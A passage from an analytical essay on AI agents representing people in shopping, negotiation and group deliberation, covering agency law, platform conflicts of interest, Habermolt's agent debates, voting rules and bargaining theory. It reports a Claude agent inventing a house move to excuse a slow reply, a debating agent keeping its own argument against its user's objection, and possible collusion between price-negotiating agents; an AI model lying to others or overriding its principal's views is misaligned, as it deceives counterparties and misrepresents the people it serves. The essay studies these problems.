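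They also answer three objections. The first is that platform agents may never matter much, because they are unreliable or because sellers will block them. The second is that people may prefer platform agents for their convenience. They reply that even a partial risk is worth acting on. Muse's growth has since weakened the claim that few people would use such agents. The third objection is that truly loyal agents aren't feasible. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, earlier attempts to decentralise the internet mostly failed, and a company that starts out on the user's side has the same incentive to change course. They answer that public support would help, and that agents can move between services more easily than people can, which weakens the platforms' hold on users.

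The incentive problem is the most serious of these. An independent maker that won't take money from sellers has to charge users. Clubic reports that OpenAI reserves its personal agents, called dots, for certain paying subscribers. If loyal agents cost money and free ones earn commission, people with less money may get agents that are less loyal as well as less capable.

The last objection is that agent advocates leave other problems unsolved, including criminal misuse and collusion between agents. Kapoor and colleagues accept this but still call agent advocates a Pareto improvement on the default, meaning that somebody gains and nobody loses. That claim is too strong, because platform companies would lose revenue and a person with no agent could do worse against somebody else's perfectly loyal one.

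### What the law asks of human agents

The law has long dealt with commissions and divided loyalties. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of American law, requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. Without the principal's consent, the agent may not act for the other side or take a benefit from a third party for arranging a deal. The consent counts only if the agent has disclosed the important facts and deals fairly.

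A human shopper who took $10.30 from the luggage shop would therefore breach this duty unless the shopper told the client and got her agreement. A useful disclosure would state that this shop pays a fee and that another sells the same suitcase for $6 less. She would learn far less from a sentence in the terms of service stating that partners may pay Meta.

Lawyers face stricter limits. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, a lawyer with a conflict between clients usually needs each client's informed consent, confirmed in writing. Even with consent, a lawyer can't represent two clients who are suing each other in the same case. The commentary to the rules also bars a lawyer from acting for both sides of a negotiation when their interests are fundamentally antagonistic, but allows one lawyer to help clients whose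 interests mostly align, such as two friends starting a business. When one lawyer has a conflict, it usually applies to every lawyer in the same firm.

The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so the program can't owe anyone loyalty. Any duty of loyalty would have to fall on the company that supplies the program, and the law is unsettled on whether supplying a shopping agent makes a company its customer's legal agent.

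### Loyal AI and the rules of 2026

Several proposals would settle the matter by making AI systems, or their makers, fiduciaries. A fiduciary has a legal duty of loyalty and care, as a trustee managing a child's inheritance does. Kapoor and colleagues cite work on loyal AI by Aguirre and colleagues (2020) and on fiduciary AI by Benthall and Shekman (2023). In Benthall and Shekman's design procedure, the designer identifies the system's principals, works out their interests, and builds the system to serve those interests loyally and with suitable care.

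Proving disloyalty would be difficult, because a maker doesn't have to write $\lambda$ into the agent's code. An agent trained on records of completed sales may learn to favour shops that pay a fee. An auditor could test for this by sending many copies of an agent the same request and changing only which shop pays. If the recommendations shift toward whichever shop pays, the agent isn't loyal, even if its maker didn't intend this.

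British regulators have mostly applied existing law. The CMA (2026), the country's competition and consumer regulator, said on the day Meta's Muse launched there in November that consumer law covers personal agents. Businesses must treat people fairly, protect their customers' interests appropriately, act in good faith and disclose key information. Its chief executive said in LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant* that Meta had made its terms fairer after talks, and that the regulator now needed to examine how Muse works in practice. Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that the new terms require Meta to use "reasonable skill and care".

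A duty of skill and care doesn't require loyalty. An agent could compare every suitcase on the market competently and still recommend the one that costs $6 more. The duty not to omit key information comes closer to requiring loyalty, and might well cover an undisclosed commission. A company can also launch an agent without commissions and add them later. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) describes a joint letter in which British regulators expect firms to check both the original launch and later product changes against the rules.

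Responsibility for an AI agent's mistakes is clearer when the agent works for the seller. Media Drum World reports that, under the CMA's March guidance, a retailer is responsible for its own AI agent even if another company built it. The guidance doesn't directly settle who pays when a shopper's own agent misunderstands her.

### One company on both sides

A shopper's agent and a shop's agent can now come from the same company. In June, Meta (2026) expanded its Business Agent, which answers customers' questions, recommends products and closes sales. More than a million businesses were already using a version of it on WhatsApp and Messenger. Larger businesses pay based on usage, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Meta Sells AI Agent for Businesses in Push to Monetize Service* (2026). People can also talk to Meta's Muse in WhatsApp, so a shopper's Meta agent could soon haggle with a shop's Meta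 agent over a sofa. Meta hasn't said whether both run on the same model. In Project Deal, a small-scale example of this arrangement, Claude represented every buyer and every seller.

Whether this is a conflict of interest depends on what the two agents share. Two lawyers from the same law school can oppose each other, but two lawyers at the same firm usually can't, because the firm holds both clients' secrets and takes both clients' money. Copies of a model that can't see each other's conversations are more like the law-school classmates. Meta runs each user's Muse on a separate virtual machine that other users' agents can't reach, which helps keep secrets apart. But Meta also resembles the firm, because it plans to earn money from Muse's sales and already charges some of the businesses on the other side.

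Suppose the shopper would pay up to $650 for the sofa and the shop would accept $500. A company that knew both figures could steer the agents to any price in between. With a 5% fee, it would earn $25 at the lowest price and $32.50 at the highest. The extra $7.50 is small compared with the $150 the shopper would lose, but over a million such sales it comes to $7.5 million.

Problems can arise even if the company keeps every secret. If a model tends to meet halfway between the opening offers, people who open with extreme demands will do better in every market where that model acts for both sides. The habit then becomes an aggregation rule that neither party chose. Sellers' agents with the same habits might also settle on high prices without explicit agreement. Clubic reports that in July France's competition authority passed on concerns from several companies it had consulted that agents negotiating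 prices might collude.

Under the Restatement, one agent may act for two principals if it deals with each in good faith and tells each that it also acts for the other, along with any facts that would reasonably affect their judgement. That seems enough for the sale of a second-hand book. The lawyers' rule is a better model for negotiating a salary or a divorce settlement, and each side should be able to insist on an agent from a company with no stake in the other side's business.

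### What an advocate owes the other party

An agent loyal to one side still has duties to the other. The Model Rules forbid a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to anyone, including an opponent, but impose no general duty to volunteer helpful facts. Under the commentary, some statements, such as price estimates and claims about what a client would accept, ordinarily don't count as material facts.

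Suppose the tenant would pay up to $1,400 a month. Her lawyer could say "she won't go above $1,350", because negotiators expect that kind of bluff. He couldn't invent an offer from another landlord, because hers might well rely on it. He could also keep quiet about her limit without lying about it.

The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, sets a stricter standard. Claude should basically never lie to anyone, even to tell a white lie, which rules out both the lawyer's bluff and the invented offer. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. Training doesn't guarantee this much honesty. The Claude agent that invented a house move in Project Deal was telling a white lie to excuse a slow reply, a month before Anthropic published the constitution.

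The 2025 editions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, word the default rule differently. The rule is that the model should not mislead the user, and users and developers can override it. This wording gives a landlord on the other side less protection, although OpenAI also requires its models to follow the law, which would rule out helping with fraud. By default, text from the other side's agent has no authority to instruct the model, which guards the user against prompt injection.

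Both companies also put other instructions ahead of the user's. Anthropic generally gives most trust to itself, then to operators (the businesses that build products on Claude), then to users. OpenAI ranks its own rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. If a letting company builds a tenant's assistant, the company is the operator and the tenant is only a user. Anthropic lets operators restrict what Claude does for users but not turn it against their basic interests. That bars the assistant from deceiving the tenant in ways that harm her, but it may still allow the assistant to leave out cheaper flats elsewhere.

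The two documents are closer to agency law on the makers' own interests. Anthropic tells Claude not to favour the company when it advises people, and OpenAI tells its models not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. These commitments address the suitcase problem directly, but each company wrote its own and can revise it.

### Anthropic's negotiating norms

The Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (2026) reported on 18 October that Anthropic has been taking advice on what more an agent should owe the other side. According to NDTV Profit's summary, two people familiar with the company's thinking said it had asked law firms how lawyers represent a client while respecting fair outcomes. The company wants what it calls "negotiating norms" for cases where its users' interests conflict. It is also considering how far an agent should trust other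 AI systems, without becoming "paranoid", as Realtid puts it. Anthropic declined to comment, so the account rests on unnamed sources.

The user could sign a digital document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Clubic compares this to a mandate in the French Civil Code, which lets one person act in another's name, but only within the powers granted. A landlord with this document could check that a tenant's agent was allowed to sign a lease. The document would also give the tenant evidence if the agent exceeded its authority.

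The landlord shouldn't see the whole mandate, though. If he knows the agent can agree to "up to $1,400 a month", he has no reason to accept less. A workable version would keep the renter's limits private and show him that the agent has authority to sign.

A simpler mandate has already worked in a British trial. Media Drum World describes an AI agent that bought nine small pizzas under a mandate, agreed with Lloyds Bank, that capped its spending per purchase and per month. The agent never received the account's security details. A cap like this limits how much an agent can lose, but it would easily allow the $206 suitcase.

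### How partisan an advocate should be

The lawyers' approach separates honesty from concern for the other side, and a little arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose an agent gives each dollar the other party gains a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, where 0 makes it a pure partisan. It will make a concession that costs its principal $c$ and benefits the other party $b$ whenever

$$w > \frac{c}{b}$$

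If moving in a week early costs the tenant $30 and saves the landlord $200, the tenant's AI would favor the move even without payment, as long as it gives the landlord's interests more than 0.15 times the weight of the tenant's. But a skilled AI that cared only about the tenant would arrange the same move and ask for $100 in return, leaving the tenant $70 better off and the landlord $100 better off. In this case, concern for the landlord mostly changes who gets the benefit. It makes more difference when the parties can't easily pay each other, or when the other side doesn't know what to ask for.

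When a tenant and landlord disagree only about rent, concern for the landlord doesn't change what the tenant's agent aims for. Each dollar the tenant saves costs the landlord a dollar, so even an agent that gives the landlord's interests a weight of 0.5 counts the saving as a net gain. It would also count the invented $1,350 offer as a gain if the landlord believed it, so honesty has to be a separate rule.

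The main argument for partisanship is that the user knows what she is getting. A company that set the weight $w$ for millions of agents would be moving money between its customers without asking them, and a mistake in the weight would misdirect money on a huge scale. The tenant may want to be generous, like the Project Deal participant who asked not to be "a haggler", but she should be the one to decide that.

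The main argument against treating AI advocates like lawyers is that courts have protections that markets often lack. An opponent in court usually has a lawyer too, and a judge enforces the rules. Someone selling a bike online may have neither protection, and may not realise he is dealing with a machine that never gets tired. The Model Rules address a similar danger by forbidding lawyers to pretend to be neutral when they deal with someone who has no lawyer. An AI advocate could follow the same rule by saying at the start whom it represents.

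The most defensible option is probably an agent that takes its user's side within fixed limits that both sides know about. It would not lie, and it would say whom it represents, disclose any fee its maker earns, and let its user decide whether to be generous. These limits may put the user at little disadvantage, since instructing agents to be ruthless gained very little in Project Swap, though nobody there had a salary at stake.

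Giving agents more concern for the other side than this could also harm people outside the conversation. If the agents of two rival shops are considerate to each other, both shops might avoid cutting prices. Shoppers would then pay more, and they would have no agent in the discussion.

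## Habermolt, where agents deliberate for absent people

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents debate on behalf of people. Joseph Low, Oscar Duys, Claude Formanek, Michiel Bakker and Lewis Hammond described it in *Habermolt* in May 2026, when it had 159 agents, 140 debates and 2,404 opinions. An agent that debates is harder to check than one that shops, because its principal may not know which debates it has joined, while a shopper can check the receipt for overpayment.

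### From an interview to a group statement

An agent on Habermolt chats with its user and saves what it learns in a text file that serves as its memory. On a schedule the user sets, it looks through the open debates and joins those where it judges it knows enough about the user's views. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences without consulting the user. A user can also send the agent to a particular debate, in which case the agent first interviews them about the topic.

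Each debate produces one consensus statement. Any agent can propose a candidate after reading everyone's opinions, every agent ranks the candidates, and a voting rule called the Schulze method determines the winner. Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and proposals at any time, and the platform recalculates the winner.

Habermolt borrows much of this from the Habermas Machine, a mediator that Google DeepMind researchers built for people who take part themselves. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, a second predicts how each person would rank them, and the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings. The participants then rank the statements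 they are shown and criticise the winner, which the machine revises.

People endorsed these statements more than ones written by human mediators, and their groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minority views somewhat more weight than that. The groups had at most five members, so the results may not hold for a whole town. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, producing a statement for each table, and then merging the statements in stages.

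If the Habermas Machine wrongly predicts someone's preferences, that person may never see a draft they would have liked, but they still write their own opinion, rank the finalists and criticise the result. On Habermolt the agent does all of this, which saves the user the 15 minutes or so that each question takes with the Habermas Machine.

### Why the agents sound alike

If the agents represent different people well, their opinions should differ. Low and colleagues tested this by turning each opinion into a list of numbers that stands for its meaning, and comparing every pair of opinions in the same debate:

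$$\text{similarity}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Two lists that point in the same direction score 1. Opinions that agents wrote unprompted averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the agents had what the researchers call a substantial memory, which could be as short as 200 characters, or about two sentences.

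The comparison is suggestive but weak, because only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, while 766 were unprompted. Users also chose which topics to be interviewed about, and may have picked ones where they held unusual views. Similarity scores reflect subject and style as well as position, so two agents that disagree about a tax can still score high. A better test would be to interview people about topics their agents had already written about, and compare the two opinions.

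Agents that users ran elsewhere, probably on a wider range of models, also sounded alike, scoring 0.747, so one model's habits are unlikely to be the whole cause. Agents with longer memories sounded slightly more alike (the correlation between memory length and similarity to the other agents was +0.15). When an agent's memory contains nothing about the topic, it may be giving its model's own view, as the voting trustees did, even though it is instructed to say that it has no clear position.

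This sameness can distort the vote as well as the discussion. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) discusses false-name-proofness, meaning that nobody can gain by voting under several names. Forty agents that all express their model's view have much the same effect as one voter with forty names. Checking for fake accounts wouldn't catch this, because each agent belongs to a real person.

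### Whether the group reaches the same outcome

An agent doesn't have to sound like its principal to represent them well. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose judging it by whether the group ends up with an equally good outcome. They measure the shortfall as

$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\ \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\omega)\mid \pi^{*},\tau\big],\ \mathbb{E}\big[Q(\omega)\mid \tilde{\pi},\tau\big]\Big)$$

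Here $\pi^{*}$ is how the people themselves would behave, $\tilde{\pi}$ is the same group with agents in place of some or all of them, and $\tau$ is the decision procedure. $Q(\omega)$ scores the outcome $\omega$ for each person, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance between the two sets of scores. Taking the maximum means a good representative must do well under every procedure and scoring method considered.

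The researchers tested this on 1,662 recorded sessions with the Habermas Machine's mediator. They trained language models to write a person's critique of the draft statement from that person's written opinion. The mediator then revised the draft using the models' critiques instead of the real ones, and another model estimated how much each person would agree with the result. Untrained models clearly lowered the estimated agreement, while trained models lowered it little or not at all, even when they replaced everyone in the group.

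One participant had warned that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model included this point in its response, while the smaller one wrote only that it agreed and that the draft captured the nuances. No person rated any of the outcomes. The agents also had an easier task than Habermolt's agents, because each had its principal's own opinion on the question.

Replacing one person with an agent changed the final statement only a little, even when the agent was poor, partly because the mediator tends to disregard unusual critiques. The test is weak because any agent counts as a perfect representative of someone the group would have ignored anyway. In a debate with 54 agents, one agent could probably rank the statements at random without changing the winner. The formal definition guards against this by considering many procedures, including ones where a single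 voice is decisive, but the experiment used only one procedure. A more revealing test would replace everyone who holds a minority view and check whether that view disappears. Jarrett and colleagues intend their agents for simulations and don't propose using them in place of people.

### Who gains by sending an agent

How well an agent does also depends on how much its principal tells it. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people, Alice and Bob, who send agents to make a joint decision. Each agent starts with a guess $\mu$ about what people generally want. If the person's true preference is $\theta$, the agent's estimate is, on average,

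$$\theta' = \lambda\theta + (1-\lambda)\mu$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. The decision is the midpoint of the two estimates, and each person's loss is the squared distance between the decision and their own preference. Revealing more also takes more effort, and revealing everything would take infinite effort, so nobody does.

Suppose the AI's guess is 0 and Alice and Bob both want 3. With the cost function that Chen and colleagues use in their simulations, $-\ln(1-\lambda)$, each reveals two thirds of their preference and the decision is 2. They would have got 3 if they had met, but each leaves some of the explaining to the other. If Alice wants 3 and Bob wants −3, each reveals eight ninths to stop the other from pulling the decision away. The decision is then 0, the same as if they had met.

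If Alice wants 3 and Bob wants 1, Alice reveals about 81% and Bob reveals nothing. The decision is about 1.2, instead of the 2 they would have reached in person. Bob is better off because the AI's guess was already close to what he wanted. In this model, agents never reduce the pair's combined loss from decisions they dislike, but they can help the person with more typical views.

Agents can still be worthwhile if attending takes a lot of time. In the last example, they reduce the pair's total losses once the time spent attending counts as a loss of more than about 1.45 for each person, in the same units. Alice gains only if her time counts as a loss of more than about 3.85, so a platform that reported only the total would hide any loss to her below that point. On a site like Habermolt, people with unusual views may likewise have to spend longer explaining themselves to be represented as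 well as everyone else.

### How the Schulze method picks a winner

Suppose nine agents rank three statements about what to do with an empty car park.

| Agents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Park | Housing | Market |
| 3 | Housing | Market | Park |
| 2 | Market | Park | Housing |

The park beats housing 6–3, housing beats the market 7–2, and the market beats the park 5–4. Whichever statement wins, a majority would prefer another one. Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, resolves such loops by comparing chains of head-to-head results, where each chain is as strong as its weakest link:

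$$P[a,b]=\max_{\text{chains from }a\text{ to }b}\ \min_{\text{links }xy} N[x,y]$$

Here $N[x,y]$ is the number of agents that prefer $x$ to $y$. Statement $a$ ranks above $b$ if $P[a,b]$ is greater than $P[b,a]$. (Schulze allows other measures of a link's strength, but they give the same result when every ballot ranks everything without ties.)

The park's direct win over housing has a strength of 6. Housing's best chain to the park goes through the market, with links of 7 and 5, so its strength is 5. The park's chain to the market through housing has links of 6 and 7, so its strength is 6, which is more than the market's direct win of 5. The park therefore wins, followed by housing and then the market.

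### Ranking statements nobody has read

Debates on Habermolt stay open, so an agent can propose a statement after the others have voted. The platform inserts the new statement at the median rank of each absent agent's list, and those agents can move it later. Low and colleagues call this lazy consensus and describe the median as an unbiased starting position.

It can still decide the result. Suppose a tenth agent proposes a reworded version of the market statement, which came last, and ranks this version first, followed by the original market statement, the park and housing. Suppose also that the new statement enters the nine other lists in second place, the median of the three ranks, and pushes the statements below it down. It then beats the park 6–4, housing 7–3 and the original market statement 8–2. It wins outright, although no other agent has considered it and its content lost the previous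 vote.

Placing the new statement third instead would leave the park as the winner, so the outcome here depends on rounding. The effect gets smaller as lists get longer. With 15 old statements, the new one would sit above eight and below seven. With an even number of old statements, the new one would sit exactly in the middle and gain no advantage.

Schulze instead counts every ranked option as better than every unranked one, so the new statement would lose 9–1 to each of the others. This protects a settled result but gives a good late proposal little chance until the other agents return. Counting only the agents that had ranked both statements would let the tenth agent decide alone. Each of these rules interprets a missing ranking in a way the absent person never chose. A safer design might stop any statement from winning until a minimum share of agents had ranked it.

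The agents are supposed to correct the placement on later visits, but few seem to have gone back to do so. Low and colleagues cite as evidence that every agent has exactly one ranking in each debate it joined.

### Whether silence is consent

Users rarely correct their agents. Of the 91 people whose Habermolt-hosted agent had submitted an opinion, 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, but the low revision rate doesn't prove it. A rate of about 9% could mean that 9% of users were misrepresented and all of them objected, or that half were misrepresented and one in six of those objected.

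Silence is reasonable evidence of consent when people know what someone has said in their name, can easily object, and have some reason to care. Habermolt's weekly email, which links to one of the agent's recent actions, is meant to meet the first two conditions. A language model picks the action that seems most likely to misrepresent the user. It checks actions only against the agent's memory, so it can't catch a mistake in the memory itself. An agent may also join far more debates than a weekly email can cover.

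Readers may also mistake a consensus among 54 agents for agreement among 54 people. The platform could avoid this by publishing how many users had seen and approved the statement alongside how many agents ranked it highly.

When users objected, they often thought their agent had been too forceful. Low and colleagues examined 12 exchanges in which users criticised what their agents had written. One user changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others wanted to add a view that their agent had left out, and one asked for simpler language. The agents' instructions probably caused some of these complaints, because they require a clear claim in the first sentence and forbid phrases such as "on the other hand". About half of the criticisms followed an email that singled out risky actions, so the sample may not be typical.

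Nine of the 12 exchanges ended with a saved revision. In one of the others, a user objected that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the point but kept its argument for a world government, and the user gave up.

A successful correction usually updates the agent's memory, which affects future debates, but the agent's earlier opinions on similar topics stay the same unless the user finds and changes each one. This takes more work when the agent has joined many debates. The platform also doesn't ask users whether the agent made a mistake or they changed their minds, even though only a mistake shows that the agent's other opinions may be wrong too.

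### Statements people accept and statements they can use

Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's process with nine other ways of producing a statement for the same ten debates. Two language models judged whether each statement represented an agent's user better than a baseline written by a single model. They also rated how easily an official could act on each statement, on a scale from 1 to 5. A statement scored 1 if it contained only principles, and 4 if it specified who must do what and included a binding detail such as a deadline.

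| Method | Preferred to baseline (GPT judge / Claude judge) | Usefulness to an official (GPT judge / Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's process | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

The researchers conclude that statements trade off specificity against agreement. This makes sense, because a specific detail such as a deadline or a named agency gives people something to reject. Habermolt's statements were vague even though its agents are told to rank vague statements low.

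Greater specificity lowered representativeness by 36 points when the GPT model was the judge, but by only 6 when the Claude model was. If the Claude model's scores are right, the platform could have a specific statement with very little loss of representativeness. Asking the users which statement they preferred would help settle which judge is right.

Counting the same rankings with a different voting rule changed the scores only slightly. In these ten debates, the voting rule seems to have mattered less than how the statements were written.

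### What no voting rule can guarantee

The choice of rule matters more when opinion is evenly divided. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules each pick a different winner from the same ballots.

Near-copies of an option can also change the result more easily under some voting rules than others. In another of their examples, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, and each gets 26%. If the option with the most first choices wins, the group eats Indian food. The Schulze method prevents this, and raising a winning option on a ballot can't make it lose. According to *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024), only one other well-established rule has similar properties. But the protection against copies works only if voters rank the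 copies next to each other. Habermolt can separate them when it inserts a statement at the median, which is how the reworded market statement could win.

In the car park example, the park wins when housing is an option. Without housing, the market beats the park 5–4, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, a rule can't always prevent a third option from affecting the order of the other two if it also accepts any set of rankings, always produces a consistent order and respects unanimous preferences. The only exception is a rule that lets one voter dictate the result.

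Another theorem, by Gibbard and Satterthwaite, implies that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences. The three agents that favour housing rank the park last. If all three falsely rank the market first, it wins with five of the nine first choices, and they avoid the park.

Conitzer and colleagues note that such tactics may be harder when voters don't know each other's preferences, but that nobody can rely on this. Habermolt shows how agents have ranked the statements and lets users change rankings at any time, so an agent told to win could work out which false ranking would help.

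One exception is when people choose a point on a scale and each wants the result as close as possible to their own choice. Suppose one person's true rating is 3 and two others say 6. If the group takes the average, the first person can lower it from 5 to 4 by claiming 0. If it takes the median, the result is 6 either way. The median could work for a budget, but not for three different plans for a car park, which don't fall on a scale.

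These limits also apply to training AI models on the judgements of people who disagree. Conitzer and colleagues point out that some standard training methods implicitly use the Borda count, a points system that handles near-copies badly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of later work, covers proofs that common ways of combining people's feedback lack properties a fair rule should have.

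Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. The agents that favour a park may represent people who would be almost as happy with housing, while those that favour housing may represent people with nowhere to live. Tessler and colleagues warn that directly counting intensity rewards people who exaggerate, and that intensity may not be comparable between people. Bargaining is another way to account for intensity, because people can concede what matters less to them in return for what matters more.

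## If every advocate were perfect

Rosa and Karl are neighbours. A phone company will pay them $100 to run a cable under their shared drive if they agree how to divide the money. Each has an AI advocate that knows exactly what its principal wants and has no other loyalties. The advocates are equally skilled, whereas some people in Project Deal had weaker agents than others.

The result can still be unfair. Rosa's advocate represents her faithfully if it gets her as much of what she wants as it can. But whether the outcome is fair also depends on how she does compared with Karl, and why.

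### How two perfect advocates would divide $100

The best-known answer comes from the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). In the Nash bargaining solution, the two sides choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks:

$$(u_R - d_R)(u_K - d_K)$$

Here $u_R$ and $u_K$ measure how good the agreement is for Rosa and Karl, and $d_R$ and $d_K$ measure how good their fallbacks are.

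If neither gets anything without a deal, and both value money at its face value, Rosa's share $x$ maximises $x(100-x)$ and they get $50 each. If the company would pay Karl $40 to run the cable along his own wall instead, Rosa's share maximises $x(60-x)$, so she gets $30 and Karl gets $70. The advocates evenly split the $60 that a deal adds, and Karl also gets the $40 he could have had without one.

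Attitudes to risk also affect the split. Suppose neither person has a fallback, but Rosa is short of money and finds a certain $25 just as good as a coin toss for $100 or nothing. A utility equal to the square root of money describes her, because $\sqrt{25}$ is half of $\sqrt{100}$. Karl is risk-neutral, so he would want $50 to give up the same coin toss. Rosa's share $x$ now maximises the product of their utilities, $\sqrt{x}\,(100-x)$, which gives her about $33. Starting from $50 each, moving a dollar to Karl raises his utility by 2% and lowers hers by only about 1%, so the product rises. It stops rising when Rosa has about $33, where both changes are about 1.5%.

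If Karl also had his $40 fallback, Rosa would get only $20. Poor people often have both disadvantages, because they have less to fall back on and can't afford to lose a deal. A better advocate wouldn't help Rosa, since hers is already perfect.

### What the rule assumes

Nash proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* lists:

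- Pareto optimality: no other agreement would make one side better off without making the other worse off.
- Symmetry: people in identical positions get the same.
- Scale invariance: the agreement stays the same if someone's utility is measured in different units.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if options that the two sides would have rejected disappear, they still choose the same agreement.

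None of these conditions concerns need, or how Karl came to have a better fallback. Scale invariance prevents the rule from considering need, because multiplying all of Rosa's utilities by a thousand doesn't change the outcome. By contrast, a single AI that added up everyone's values with weights would have to compare how much things matter to different people. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that a condition that each person do better than their fallback can replace Pareto optimality without changing the result.

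The fourth condition is the easiest to doubt. Suppose the company refuses to pay Karl more than $60. The Nash solution is still $50 each, because that split is still available. But Karl can now hope for at most $60, while Rosa can hope for $100. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which its namesakes derived from a different set of conditions in 1975, each side gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain:

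$$\frac{u_R-d_R}{\bar{u}_R-d_R}=\frac{u_K-d_K}{\bar{u}_K-d_K}$$

Here $\bar{u}_R$ and $\bar{u}_K$ are the best results Rosa and Karl could each get. With the cap, Rosa gets $62.50 and Karl gets $37.50. If there is no cap but Rosa fears risk, she gets about $38 instead of $33.

This rule also guarantees that new options in someone's favour never leave that person worse off, which the Nash solution doesn't. Suppose two people can each get 75 points, or either can get 100 while the other gets nothing, and they can also choose by lottery among these options. Then a new option gives the first person 100 points and the second 70. Whatever the first person gets, the second can now get at least as much as before, and usually more. Yet the Nash solution switches to the new option, which cuts the second person's points from 75 to 70. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would raise both to about 77.

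According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), every known solution fails some condition we might want a fair procedure to meet, and none is clearly best. Perfect advocates would therefore have reason to argue about which rule to use as well as about the money, since Rosa does better under one rule and Karl under the other.

### The pianist and the trumpeter

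The philosopher Richard Braithwaite used bargaining theory to settle a dispute between two musicians in a lecture he published in 1955. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet, and each can hear the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives figures for how much each man likes each kind of evening, with 1 for his favourite and 0 for his least favourite:

| Who plays | Value to Luke | Value to Matthew |
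|---|---|---|
| Luke alone | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both at once | 0 | 1/9 |

If they can't agree, both play at once. This is the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew, who hates silence more. Matthew therefore has less to lose if talks fail and can hold out for more, which bargaining theorists call a threat advantage.

Suppose Luke plays alone on a fraction $p$ of evenings and Matthew plays alone on the rest. The Nash solution maximises

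$$\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{p}{2}\right)\left(\frac{8}{9}-\frac{7p}{9}\right)$$

which gives $p = 1/14$, so Luke gets one evening in fourteen. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives him four in eleven. Braithwaite preferred another rule, under which Matthew played on 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's.

Luke's share is small partly because he doesn't much mind listening to a trumpet, but it also depends heavily on the fallback. If the house had a rule that nobody could play until both agreed, the fallback would be silence. With the same tastes and the same advocates, the Nash solution would then give Luke 13 evenings in 42, more than four times as many as before.

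In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) objected that threats are no basis for fairness. He imagined that Matthew played the drums and didn't care whether Luke, now a violinist, played at the same time. Matthew would then gain nothing from an agreement, so on Braithwaite's analysis it would be fair for him to play whenever he liked. Rawls thought this showed that something had gone wrong.

Rawls thought the mistake was to start from a particular case and take everyone's preferences and position as given. He thought people should instead commit to general principles for judging complaints before they know what circumstances those principles will apply to. Luke and Matthew would need a rule about noise that each could accept whether he turned out to be the pianist or the trumpeter. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a later book in which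 Rawls also rejects wealth, political power and native talents as a basis for political justice.

This objection is especially strong against perfect advocates. Rawls wanted people to set aside the advantages of their own position, while an advocate's job is to know those advantages and make the most of them.

### Fairness as a bargain

Other philosophers think fairness has to rest on bargaining. The best known is David Gauthier, who wrote *Morals by Agreement* (1986). One attraction of his approach is that everyone gains from the agreement and so has a reason to keep it. Rawls's principles, by contrast, might require Matthew to give up an advantage he really has, and he could ask why he should.

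But this argument doesn't settle how to divide the evenings. By the figures above, both men prefer any division of solo evenings to playing at once, so Matthew would also have a reason to keep an agreement that gave Luke half. To pick one division, Gauthier needed a further argument, and he held that rational bargainers would make the largest proportional concession as small as possible. For two people, his rule gives the same result as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so Luke would get four evenings in eleven.

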